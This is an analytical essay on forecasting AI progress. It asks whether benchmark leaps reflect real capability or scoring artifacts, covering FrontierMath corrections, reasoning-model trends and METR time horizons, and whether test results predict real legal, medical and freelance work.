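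Adoption may also jump once AI passes a certain level of quality. Suppose a task takes a professional an hour. Checking AI's attempt takes half an hour and catches every error, but if there is an error, the professional has to do the task from scratch. If AI succeeds with probability *p*, the average time in hours is 0.5 + (1 − *p*). If the professional doesn't check, they spend no time, but each error reaches the client and costs the equivalent of 50 hours of work, so the average cost in hours is 50 × (1 − *p*).

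| AI's success rate | Average cost with checking | Average cost without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 25 hours |
| 75% | 45 minutes | 12.5 hours |
| 95% | 33 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 99% | 31 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 99.9% | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |

As the AI's success rate rises from 95% to 99%, a professional who checks all its work saves only two more minutes per task. At about 99%, checking starts to take more time than it saves by catching errors, so the professional no longer has a part in the task. Someone who extrapolated from the earlier savings would not predict this. The threshold depends on how serious an error is. If an error is as bad as losing 500 hours of work, the success rate has to reach about 99.9%, so AI should take over routine letters long before cancer diagnoses.

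Slow adoption is also poor evidence that AI lacks ability. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, believes that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if the rules allowed it. AuntMinnie's opinion article *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* argues that AI isn't ready. Katz has a budget to balance, so his opinion is not neutral, but if he is even partly right, the number of radiologists reflects the rules more than AI's ability.

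Wide use of a tool is equally poor evidence of its ability. In 2001 Medicare began paying extra for mammograms read with early diagnostic software, and by 2010 radiologists were using it for about 74% of American mammograms. Mousa describes large studies in which the software led to more biopsies or repeat visits without finding more cancers, and Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. The episode also shows that doctors can adopt software quickly when someone pays them to use it.

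### Adoption in medicine and law

Current figures for medicine fit the view that use lags behind ability. According to AuntMinnie, roughly half of American radiologists use AI in some way, even though radiology has more approved AI products than any other field. Using AI may mean only that a program moves urgent scans to the top of the list. In a 2025 survey cited by Mousa, only 19% of respondents who had begun to test or use AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. When radiologists use AI, the time savings are modest. In its trial, RADAR cut radiologists' reading time by 30.7%. If reading takes 36% of the working day, that saves 11% of the day, so each radiologist could handle about 12% more scans.

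Law firms can use drafting programs without a regulator's approval, so law has no equivalent of the FDA's list of devices. Adoption in law depends more on whether AI's work is good enough to be worth checking. Mertens and colleagues' graders judged only about half of AI's responses to legal tasks usable without edits. On the assumptions in the table, a lawyer who checked work of that quality would save no time. A firm that uses the best models should do better. As quality improves, lawyers could therefore adopt AI faster than radiologists did, but a licensed lawyer would still have to be responsible for the advice.

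## Are the leaps in AI itself or in how it is measured?

Measured progress in AI should come in leaps if breakthroughs set the pace, and look smooth if many small advances do. The record contains apparent leaps, but a test can show a leap even when the AI is improving steadily. A forecaster who mistakes such a result for a breakthrough will think AI is less predictable than it is, and one who dismisses a real leap as an artifact of the test will extrapolate the wrong trend.

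### How often technologies leap

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last expanded in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, offers a base rate for sudden jumps from the history of technology. It measures each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It counts jumps of ten to 100 years as moderate and bigger ones as large, and calls a jump robust if it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

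The study covered 38 trends in 21 areas, including bridge spans, book production and explosives. Twenty had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 12 had a large, robust jump. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight. But penicillin did not produce even a ten-year jump in the trend for American deaths from syphilis.

AI Impacts (2019) started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have leapt and pursued the promising ones, so the 32% of trends with a large, robust jump is roughly an upper bound for technologies in general. Many of the trends span centuries. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any one year, but about 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind. The difference matters for AI because new records are frequent. Epoch AI lists 13 record-setting reasoning models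 in the 21 months to June 2026. At 1.4% each, the chance of at least one large jump among 13 results is 17%, while the yearly rate gives 0.2% for two years.

Two of the trends come from AI. AlexNet, the breakthrough neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and convinced many researchers of the value of deep learning, was not ten years ahead of the trend in error rates, though the comparison used only two earlier years. The ratings of the best chess programs also had no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018.

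But ten years is far too high a threshold for a field that moves this fast. Suppose AI leapt overnight from 12-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, a year of work. At METR's slowest doubling time of 196 days, that would put it only four years ahead of the trend, and AI Impacts would not count the leap as even a moderate discontinuity. The study is good evidence that jumps equal to a century of progress are rare, but it can't rule out a leap big enough to make a two-year forecast come true.

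It also shows that the choice of curve can create or remove a leap. Warship tonnage jumped 11 times against a linear or exponential trend, but never against a hyperbolic one. Thirteen of the 16 trends in single product features, such as a ship's size, had a jump, compared with two of the six trends in how well a product did its job. If AI follows the same pattern, its scores on a benchmark of one skill will leap more often than the quality of its work across a lawyer's or doctor's whole job, though six performance trends are too few to say so with confidence.

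### How steady improvement can look like a leap

Suppose a task has 50 steps and one wrong step ruins the result. If AI gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of its attempts. At 99% per step, it completes 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A nine-percentage-point improvement per step therefore looks like a leap from useless to fairly good to someone who looks only at finished tasks.

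In the table below, the odds of getting a step right start at nine to one and double every year, so the underlying ability, measured in log-odds, improves at a constant rate.

| Year | Steps correct | 5-step tasks completed | 50-step tasks completed | 500-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 59% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 94.7% | 76% | 7% | 0% |
| 2 | 97.3% | 87% | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | 98.6% | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
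| 4 | 99.3% | 97% | 71% | 3% |

A researcher who tested only 50-step tasks, and only in years 0 and 3, would report a leap from 0.5% to 50%. A researcher who tested only 500-step tasks would record only zeros for three years and might conclude that AI lacked some essential ability. Real errors do less damage than those in this example, because AI can notice and fix some of them, but the example still shows why a long run of zeros is poor evidence that an ability is far away.

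Researchers have disputed whether large language models gain abilities suddenly or only appear to because of how they are measured. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples, including arithmetic, on which models scored near chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply.

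Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring caused most of these leaps. On one large collection of tests, over 92% of the apparent leaps appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures. One gives no credit unless the answer is exactly right, so a model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum scores the same as one that gets none. When the researchers counted how many digits were wrong instead, the arithmetic of GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. They also produced apparent leaps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, just by scoring them more harshly.

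Harsh scoring explains many sudden abilities but not all of them. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, models did no better than chance until their text prediction passed a certain threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

Professional work is often all-or-nothing too. One disastrous clause can make a contract unusable, so a leap in the share of usable contracts would be real to a client even if AI's drafting had improved steadily. Someone who had scored the individual clauses could have predicted the leap.

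### Reasoning models and the faster trend

The best evidence of a real break comes from the autumn of 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores of record-setting models with and without reasoning. The lines rise by about 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for reasoning models.

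The gap between the two lines on the day o1-mini came out gives an estimate of the size of the leap. The line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for ordinary models at about 132.6. The difference of 4.7 points equals roughly nine months of progress at the old pace. This estimate is uncertain because the 90% range was 133 to 141 for the next reasoning model and 127 to 138 for the next ordinary model.

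The change of pace affected the forecast date much more than the leap did. If expert-level work in some profession required a score of 180 (an invented level), the old trend line would have reached it in early 2032. A nine-month leap with no change of pace would have moved the date to mid-2031. The new line reaches it in the autumn of 2027. AI Impacts found similar changes of pace in older technologies. For example, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43 after the invention of the printing press.

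Some of the evidence doesn't fit a single break. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well they predicted the following months. Two separate lines predicted best on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, but several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and the acceleration in time horizons to October. The April date may precede that model because a line that can bend but not jump has to steepen early to reach the later scores.

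Even if the break was real, it may not have come from one idea. Over the same few months, AI companies used more reinforcement learning, let models use more computing power on each answer and trained them to write out their reasoning. People can count this as one breakthrough or as three improvements that happened to arrive together, depending on whether they believe progress comes from breakthroughs or follows trends.

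The break may also be narrower than the ECI suggests. The three series that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML has just one year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. But if the acceleration is limited to work that AI companies can check automatically, a forecaster should hesitate to apply the faster trend to law or medicine.

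### A predicted plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) accept that reasoning caused a burst of progress but argue that the burst will end. They fitted S-curves in two ways to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025.

The simpler method was to fit a single S-curve to the time horizons. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had argued that any inflection point was far in the future.

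The second model separates what a language model can do without reasoning from what reasoning adds:

horizon = *a* × base ability × (1 + *b* × reasoning ability)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve over time, and *a* and *b* are constants. Models that don't reason have a reasoning ability of zero. The two abilities multiply because reasoning helps only if the base model is good. Ge and colleagues found that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and predicted that reasoning ability would pass its inflection point on 6 June 2026. They also proved that a product of S-curves with staggered inflection points can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last inflection point, after which it levels off. On this account, METR's trend came from one technology taking over as gains from another slowed, and anyone who extends the trend is predicting that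 breakthroughs will keep arriving.

The average squared error was 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues warn against comparing these numbers directly, because the S-curves have more adjustable constants and the paper tests every curve on the data used to fit it. They also measured errors in the horizons themselves, so missing a two-minute horizon by ten minutes counts the same as missing a two-hour horizon by ten minutes. As a result, the S-curves mostly describe the last few models. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where the first error counts far more than the second.

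Later models provide a better test of the single S-curve, and their results don't fit it. The curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. At that point, in June 2025, the best horizons were between the one hour of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and the 2 hours 17 minutes of GPT-5 in August, so the ceiling should be between two and 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that range in November 2025, before the paper came out, and even the bottom of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is above it.

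The two-part model did better but was also too low. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. If GPT-5's horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached roughly seven hours by that date. The website Globaia reports a METR horizon of about 17 hours in April. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, but both the model and METR's own long-run trend would be too low even if the true figure were ten.

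There is no sign so far of the levelling-off expected after June 2026. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 in mid-September, almost exactly the value extrapolated from the trend line for reasoning models. ECI and time horizons are closely linked, so a plateau in time horizons should have flattened that line too, though three months is a short time to see it.

Ge and colleagues wanted to show how little the data could rule out, and did not claim to have a reliable forecast. They had a good case, because 15 data points are too few to determine where an S-curve will level off. The weakness of their hypothesis is its exception for new breakthroughs. If progress continues, a defender can always credit a breakthrough that nobody named at the time. To make the prediction testable, someone would have to list in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

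### FrontierMath in percentages and log-odds

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours each. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%; the previous best was 2%. By the end of 2025, the best score was 40.7%, according to an analysis by Epoch AI. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that it had reached 94% by September 2026.

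The score rose by about 39 percentage points in the 13 months to the end of 2025 and by 53 in the next nine months, so the pace roughly doubled. In log-odds, the same history supports either the trend view or the breakthrough view, depending on whether the o3 result is included. Without o3, the log-odds rose by 3.5 in the first period and 3.1 in the second, or 3.2 a year and then 4.2 a year, which is fairly steady. With o3, they rose by 2.7 in about a month, by only 0.8 during 2025, and then at 4.2 a year.

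There is no good reason to leave o3 out, but the size and date of its leap are open to doubt. The 24% score came from OpenAI's own test, while Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, measured at most about 18.7%. OpenAI also didn't release o3 until April 2025. Using Epoch AI's score and the release date makes the leap slightly smaller and spreads it over about five months instead of one.

A bigger problem with the 2026 surge is that the test changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

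GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the original FrontierMath problems (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*) and 82% on the corrected ones (The Aggregate Digest, 2026). The correction alone raised its log-odds of a correct answer by 1.5, about half of the apparent gain in 2026.

The original score was 61% of the corrected one, so dividing the older scores by 0.61 gives a rough estimate of what they would have been on sound problems. The 61% is close to the share of problems that had no errors, 58%, as one would expect if a model could hardly ever get credit for a faulty problem.

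| When | Reported score | Log-odds | Score after rough adjustment | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024, before o3 | 2% | −3.9 | 3% | −3.4 |
| December 2024, o3 announced | 24% | −1.2 | 40% | −0.4 |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | −0.4 | 67% | 0.7 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 2.8 | 94% | 2.8 |

After the adjustment, log-odds still leap by 3.0 at o3, then rise by 1.1 during 2025 and at a rate of 2.7 a year in 2026. Progress still speeds up after 2025, but by a factor of about 2.4 instead of more than five, or 1.8 with Epoch AI's lower score for o3. The adjustment assumes that errors were equally common in easy and hard problems, which nobody has shown. Even so, it suggests that the leap of late 2024 mostly reflected better AI, while the surge of 2026 was largely an artifact of the test.

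Faulty problems may also explain why AI seemed to be nearing a limit. By October 2025, Epoch AI had found that models had between them solved 57% of FrontierMath's problems at least once. Epoch knew of errors in only 2% of the problems, allowed for 10% to be cautious, and concluded that about 20% were probably beyond the models of the time. But almost exactly 57% of the problems later turned out to be sound, so errors in the answer key, rather than the models' ability, may have set the apparent limit.

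Errors in the problems also affect how forecasts are judged. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people, whose median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The median had been about 30% too low before the o3 announcement and about 10% too high just after it. The analyst had expected the score to pass 50%, had considered even 75% reasonable, and concluded from the result that o3 had impressed forecasters too much. The best score on sound problems would have been around 67%, so the analyst's original expectation may have been right, and the conclusion about o3 may have been a mistake.

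Todd predicted in August 2025 that AI would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He gives two reasons for being so far off. He didn't know whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. The two rises are almost the same size in log-odds, 0.7 and 0.8.

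### Open problems in mathematics

Unlike FrontierMath's problems, open problems have no known answers, and within a year AI's record on them went from almost nothing to results that nobody expected so soon. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database of AI attempts at the hundreds of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The success rate was 1–2%, mostly on the easier questions. Howlett's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reported that in June the best model got six or seven of ten research-level problems right in a test called First Proof.

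In September, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Todd writes that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November.

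Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054, but AI did so 21 months after the survey. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

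An error of that size shows that the researchers were wrong, but it doesn't prove that AI's abilities leapt. The ECI was on its trend line in the month AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The researchers misjudged how capable AI would have to be to solve such a problem, or how fast it was already improving.

Famous open problems are also an especially harsh test, because a nearly complete proof earns no credit and very few problems are famous enough to make the news. A count of solved Millennium problems would stay at zero through years of steady improvement and then rise quickly, much like the 500-step tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, because a long proof needs new ideas as well as many correct steps. Still, the results could have come this close together without a sudden change in AI during 2026.

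The results also can't be plotted on one curve, because the January figure covers attempts by many people with different models, First Proof was a selected set of ten, and the autumn count leaves out failures. It is unclear how much computing power each solution took. A company that uses a hundred times as much on a problem may solve it without any improvement in the model.

### Data that could settle it

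The easiest check would be to rerun old models on corrected tests. Testing o3 and the best ordinary model of late 2024 on the current FrontierMath problems, with the same computing budget as today's models, would make the rough adjustment above unnecessary. Giving partial credit would also help. A leap in the share of finished proofs would be due to the scoring if the share of correct steps rose smoothly, and to the AI itself if that share leapt too.

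Tests on open problems also need a fixed budget. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) presents 68 significant Erdős problems, unsolved in August 2026, that AI has to prove or disprove at a limited cost. Repeating the test would show whether the success rate rises steadily or suddenly, at least until AI has solved most of the problems.

AI companies have better data on these leaps than anyone outside. They test models during training, often long before release, so they can tell whether abilities that seem to leap between two public models in fact improved gradually. They also know how much computing power went into each model. Without those figures, outsiders can't easily tell whether a leap came from a new idea or from more computing power.

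The most useful new evidence on professional work would be a long series of results in law, medicine or accountancy, marked by practitioners and going back to models from before September 2024. If those results started improving faster at the same time as the ECI, the acceleration was general. If they kept improving at the old pace, reasoning models mainly improved the kinds of work that a computer can mark.

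A result this December could fit either a plateau or the trend. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models reaches 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% range from 166 to 176, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September was already at the bottom of that range. If the trend continues at 14 points a year, the best score will be about 184 by the end of 2027. A best score still close to 170 by then would be strong evidence that Ge and colleagues were right about the plateau, though early.

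## Do test results predict performance in real professional work?

Faster progress on benchmarks brings expert-level AI closer only if higher scores mean better professional work. Law and medicine are good fields for checking this because AI passed both professions' licensing exams years ago, and researchers have since tested it on tasks closer to real practice.

### From the bar exam to legal work

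In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* listed a score of 298 out of 400 for GPT-4 on a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, which most American states use to license lawyers. OpenAI placed this score in the top 10% of test-takers. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had scored in the bottom 10%.

GPT-4's bar exam result is old, but it shows how an accurate score can still mislead. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez (2024) examined whom OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with and found that it ranked near the 90th percentile only against people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. It ranked much lower against other groups.

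| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | GPT-4's percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | About 90th | not given |
| July test-takers | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time test-takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. The last row matters most for expert-level work, because it includes only people who qualified as lawyers. On the essays, the part of the exam most like a lawyer's writing, GPT-4 did better than only about 15% of them. Even this comparison sets a lower standard than expert work, since people who have just passed the bar exam have little or no experience practicing law.

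In 2024, Magesh and colleagues put about 200 questions to early AI legal research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sold to law firms. Their paper, *Hallucination-Free?*, reports that the tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers between 17% and 33% of the time, even though they looked up real documents first.

By October 2025, AI had outscored lawyers on a test of legal research. The testing company Vals AI compared three legal research products and ChatGPT with lawyers on about 200 questions of American law. The AI systems scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers, who worked without generative AI, scored 69%. But the questions were supplied, so the test did not measure the ability to work out what to ask.

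*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) is a randomised trial of AI in legal drafting. It gave 127 law students six assignments and randomly varied whether they used OpenAI's o1-preview, a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or no AI. AI improved the quality of the work on four of the six assignments. Where o1-preview clearly raised productivity, measured as quality per minute, the gain was between 34% and 140%. It also introduced more invented facts and citations, while students who used Vincent AI made about as many such errors as students without AI. The trial measured how much AI helps students, so it is weak evidence about whether AI alone would match an experienced lawyer.

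AI did much worse when the work had many steps. The benchmark APEX-Agents tests whether AI, given files and office software, can produce work that a corporate lawyer, management consultant or banking analyst might hand in. Its developer, Mercor, reported in January 2026 that the best model completed 24% of the 480 tasks on the first attempt. Just three months earlier, AI had beaten lawyers at answering research questions.

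Newer models have probably improved on this. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google said in September its new model led on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which covers legal research and drafting. That ranking compares the model only with other models, and comparing it with lawyers would require their scores on the same tasks.

### From medical exams to patient care

Scores on medical licensing questions rose just as quickly. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American licensing exam, and a passing score is about 60%. Google's models answered 67.6% correctly in December 2022, 86.5% in May 2023 and 91.1% in spring 2024. These results are also dated, and the test no longer distinguishes the best models from one another.

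Exam questions list the relevant symptoms, but patients may not know which of their symptoms are relevant. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, tested what difference this makes. They gave 1,298 people in Britain doctor-written descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do, with options ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three AI models or to a control group that could use any other source, such as a search engine.

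Given the full description directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and the people who used them did so in fewer than 44.2%. The people with AI did no better than the control group on either question. They often left out important details, and when a model gave them several suggestions, they struggled to tell the good ones from the bad.

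The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are all now old, and a better model might ask the questions that these did not. But higher MedQA scores could not have revealed the problem, because MedQA doesn't test whether a model can get the facts by questioning someone.

Doctors know what to tell a model, but they may ignore its answer. In a randomised trial that Goh and colleagues published in October 2024, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, barely above the 74% for those with only their usual resources, even though GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it. AI helped more in a second trial, published in 2025, which tested 92 doctors on decisions about treatment. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points more than those without.

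AI looks best when researchers compare it with doctors who have no help. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which the diagnostician has to ask questions and order tests. Microsoft's system reached up to 85.5% accuracy, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20%. But the doctors could not consult books, colleagues or a search engine, as they normally would, and the journal chooses cases because they are unusual. The study is good evidence that AI can gather information and not only answer set questions, but much weaker evidence that AI is four times as good as a doctor at everyday cases.

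The effects are smaller in working clinics. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. Some clinicians had an OpenAI model that checked their notes in the background and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The share of patients who later said they felt no better did not differ significantly between the two groups. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a real benefit could have been too small to detect.

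The strongest evidence on outcomes comes from a narrower kind of AI. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI decided which mammograms needed a second reader and marked suspicious areas. AI cut the number of readings by 44%. In results published in January 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, so the AI group did at least as well. The trial was more informative than a higher score on stored images would have been, because it tested a finished product in the setting where hospitals would use it, with a radiologist still responsible for every scan.

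### Set tasks and whole projects

Two benchmarks of paid work show how much the form of a test matters. OpenAI's GDPval measures the share of blind comparisons in which AI's work beats or ties a professional's. The *Remote Labor Index* uses entire freelance projects. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare AI's work with a paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept it. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which AI does at least as well as the professional.

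| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| What AI has to produce | A document, spreadsheet, presentation or similar | A finished freelance project |
| Average time a professional needs | About 7 hours | About 25 hours |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (September 2025) | 2.5% (October 2025) |
| Later score | 84.9%, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 16.1%, Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) |

The average of 25 hours per project comes from Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, which reports over 6,000 hours of work across 240 projects. Clark (2026) gives the dates of the two Remote Labor Index scores in *Import AI 464*.

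The gap remains even when the same model takes both tests. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the Remote Labor Index's projects, whereas it scored 85% on the other test.

Task length doesn't explain much of it either. On METR's tasks, each doubling in length lowered GPT-5's log-odds of success by about 0.56. An increase from seven hours to 25 is 1.8 doublings, which would lower a score of 85% only to about 67%. Mertens and colleagues found an even weaker effect of length.

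Most of the gap must therefore come from the kind of work and how the tests judge it. Freelance projects include animation, audio, architecture and computer-aided design. AI has to operate specialised software and notice when a model of a building looks wrong. A project with one broken file may be useless to the client. GDPval gives AI the files it needs and a description of what to produce, and it mostly requires text and tables, which language models handle best. It also counts ties as successes, so an AI exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%.

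GDPval covers occupations much closer to law and medicine than the Remote Labor Index does, which includes tasks such as animating a logo. The Remote Labor Index is closer to practice in requiring everything a client paid for. Neither includes the whole job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both benchmarks and APEX-Agents. They expected higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but concluded that even very high scores would not mean that AI could automate digital professions from end to end, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained.

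The low scores may not last long. From October 2025 to July 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose by 2.0 in log-odds, a rate of 2.7 a year. The best score on GDPval rose by 1.8 in log-odds in seven months, a rate of 3.1 a year. If the best score on the Remote Labor Index kept rising at the same rate, the best AI would complete half of the projects by about March 2027. But this extrapolation uses only two scores, and more than a third of the rise between them came from one model, Fable 5, which scored almost twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8 (8.3%).

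### Success rates inside AI companies

Benchmarks have to use prepared tasks, but in 2026 OpenAI began publishing how often AI agents succeed at the real work its researchers give them. OpenAI reports that from March to October, the success rate doubled to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The success rates and task lengths are both approximate. OpenAI explained in September that it used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded, and that task length was an estimate of how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Its figures at that time also included successes with human help, and in the preceding six months people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

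That helps explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI can meet this definition and still fail at most day-long tasks without that direction.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the companies' figures to estimate 80% time horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Horizons on METR's tests are far longer, and Naam argues that the gap is growing.

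OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. METR's formula needs only two points, so the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale can represent the length of its tasks. These midpoints are 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
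| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last figure matches Naam's partly by luck. Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, but the calculation in the table makes no such allowance. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, removing them would raise the implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26. The calculation is also sensitive to small errors, because it extends a line from tasks of several hours down to tasks of several minutes. If the success rate on the shorter tasks had been 44% instead of 46%, the horizon would have been 9 minutes, and at 48% it would have been 26. The true figure is therefore probably in the tens of minutes, and certainly far less than a working day.

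Naam's claim about growth depends on the success rate. At the rates in the table, the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double, while the 50% horizon doubles in about five months, almost as fast as on METR's chart. Between March and October, AI agents became able to do much longer tasks some of the time, but the length of task they could do dependably hardly increased. Dependability matters more for professional work, so Naam is right to emphasise the slower growth rate, though it is also the less certain of the two.

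Google's nine-minute figure is harder to interpret because it comes from a chart for a single period, which cannot show a trend, and Naam describes no adjustment like the one for OpenAI. The two companies' figures are therefore not comparable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in general terms, finding that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development without significantly accelerating it from end to end.

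**How large is the gap?** Naam puts the horizon expected from METR's tests at 33 times OpenAI's figure (about nine hours) and 41 times Google's (about six hours). METR did not measure these horizons. Naam inferred them from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart that Naam cites is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Measured against four hours, the gap is about 15 times for OpenAI and 27 times for Google, although Mythos is another company's model.

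Much of the remaining difference may arise because METR times people who are new to the code. Naam notes that a specialist who already knows the code may be as much as ten times faster. Four hours on METR's scale could then be as little as 24 minutes of a specialist's time, which is close to OpenAI's 16 minutes. OpenAI does not say whose speed it estimates, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, METR's tests and OpenAI's records are largely consistent in what they show about AI.

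Other corrections are too small to matter here or would widen the gap. For example, ErnestScribbler found that taking people's failed attempts into account would make AI's horizons 28–47% longer.

Real tasks are also less forgiving than tests. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that, as METR itself acknowledges, none of METR's test tasks involve working with other agents, few involve a scarce resource, and few penalize mistakes. To examine the effect of automatic scoring, METR (2025) gave an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 18 real requests for changes to two large software projects. The projects' maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to complete each one. The model's code passed the maintainers' own tests in 38% of attempts, but none of the work that METR reviewed was ready to use as it stood, because it lacked proper tests and documentation or the code was of poor quality.

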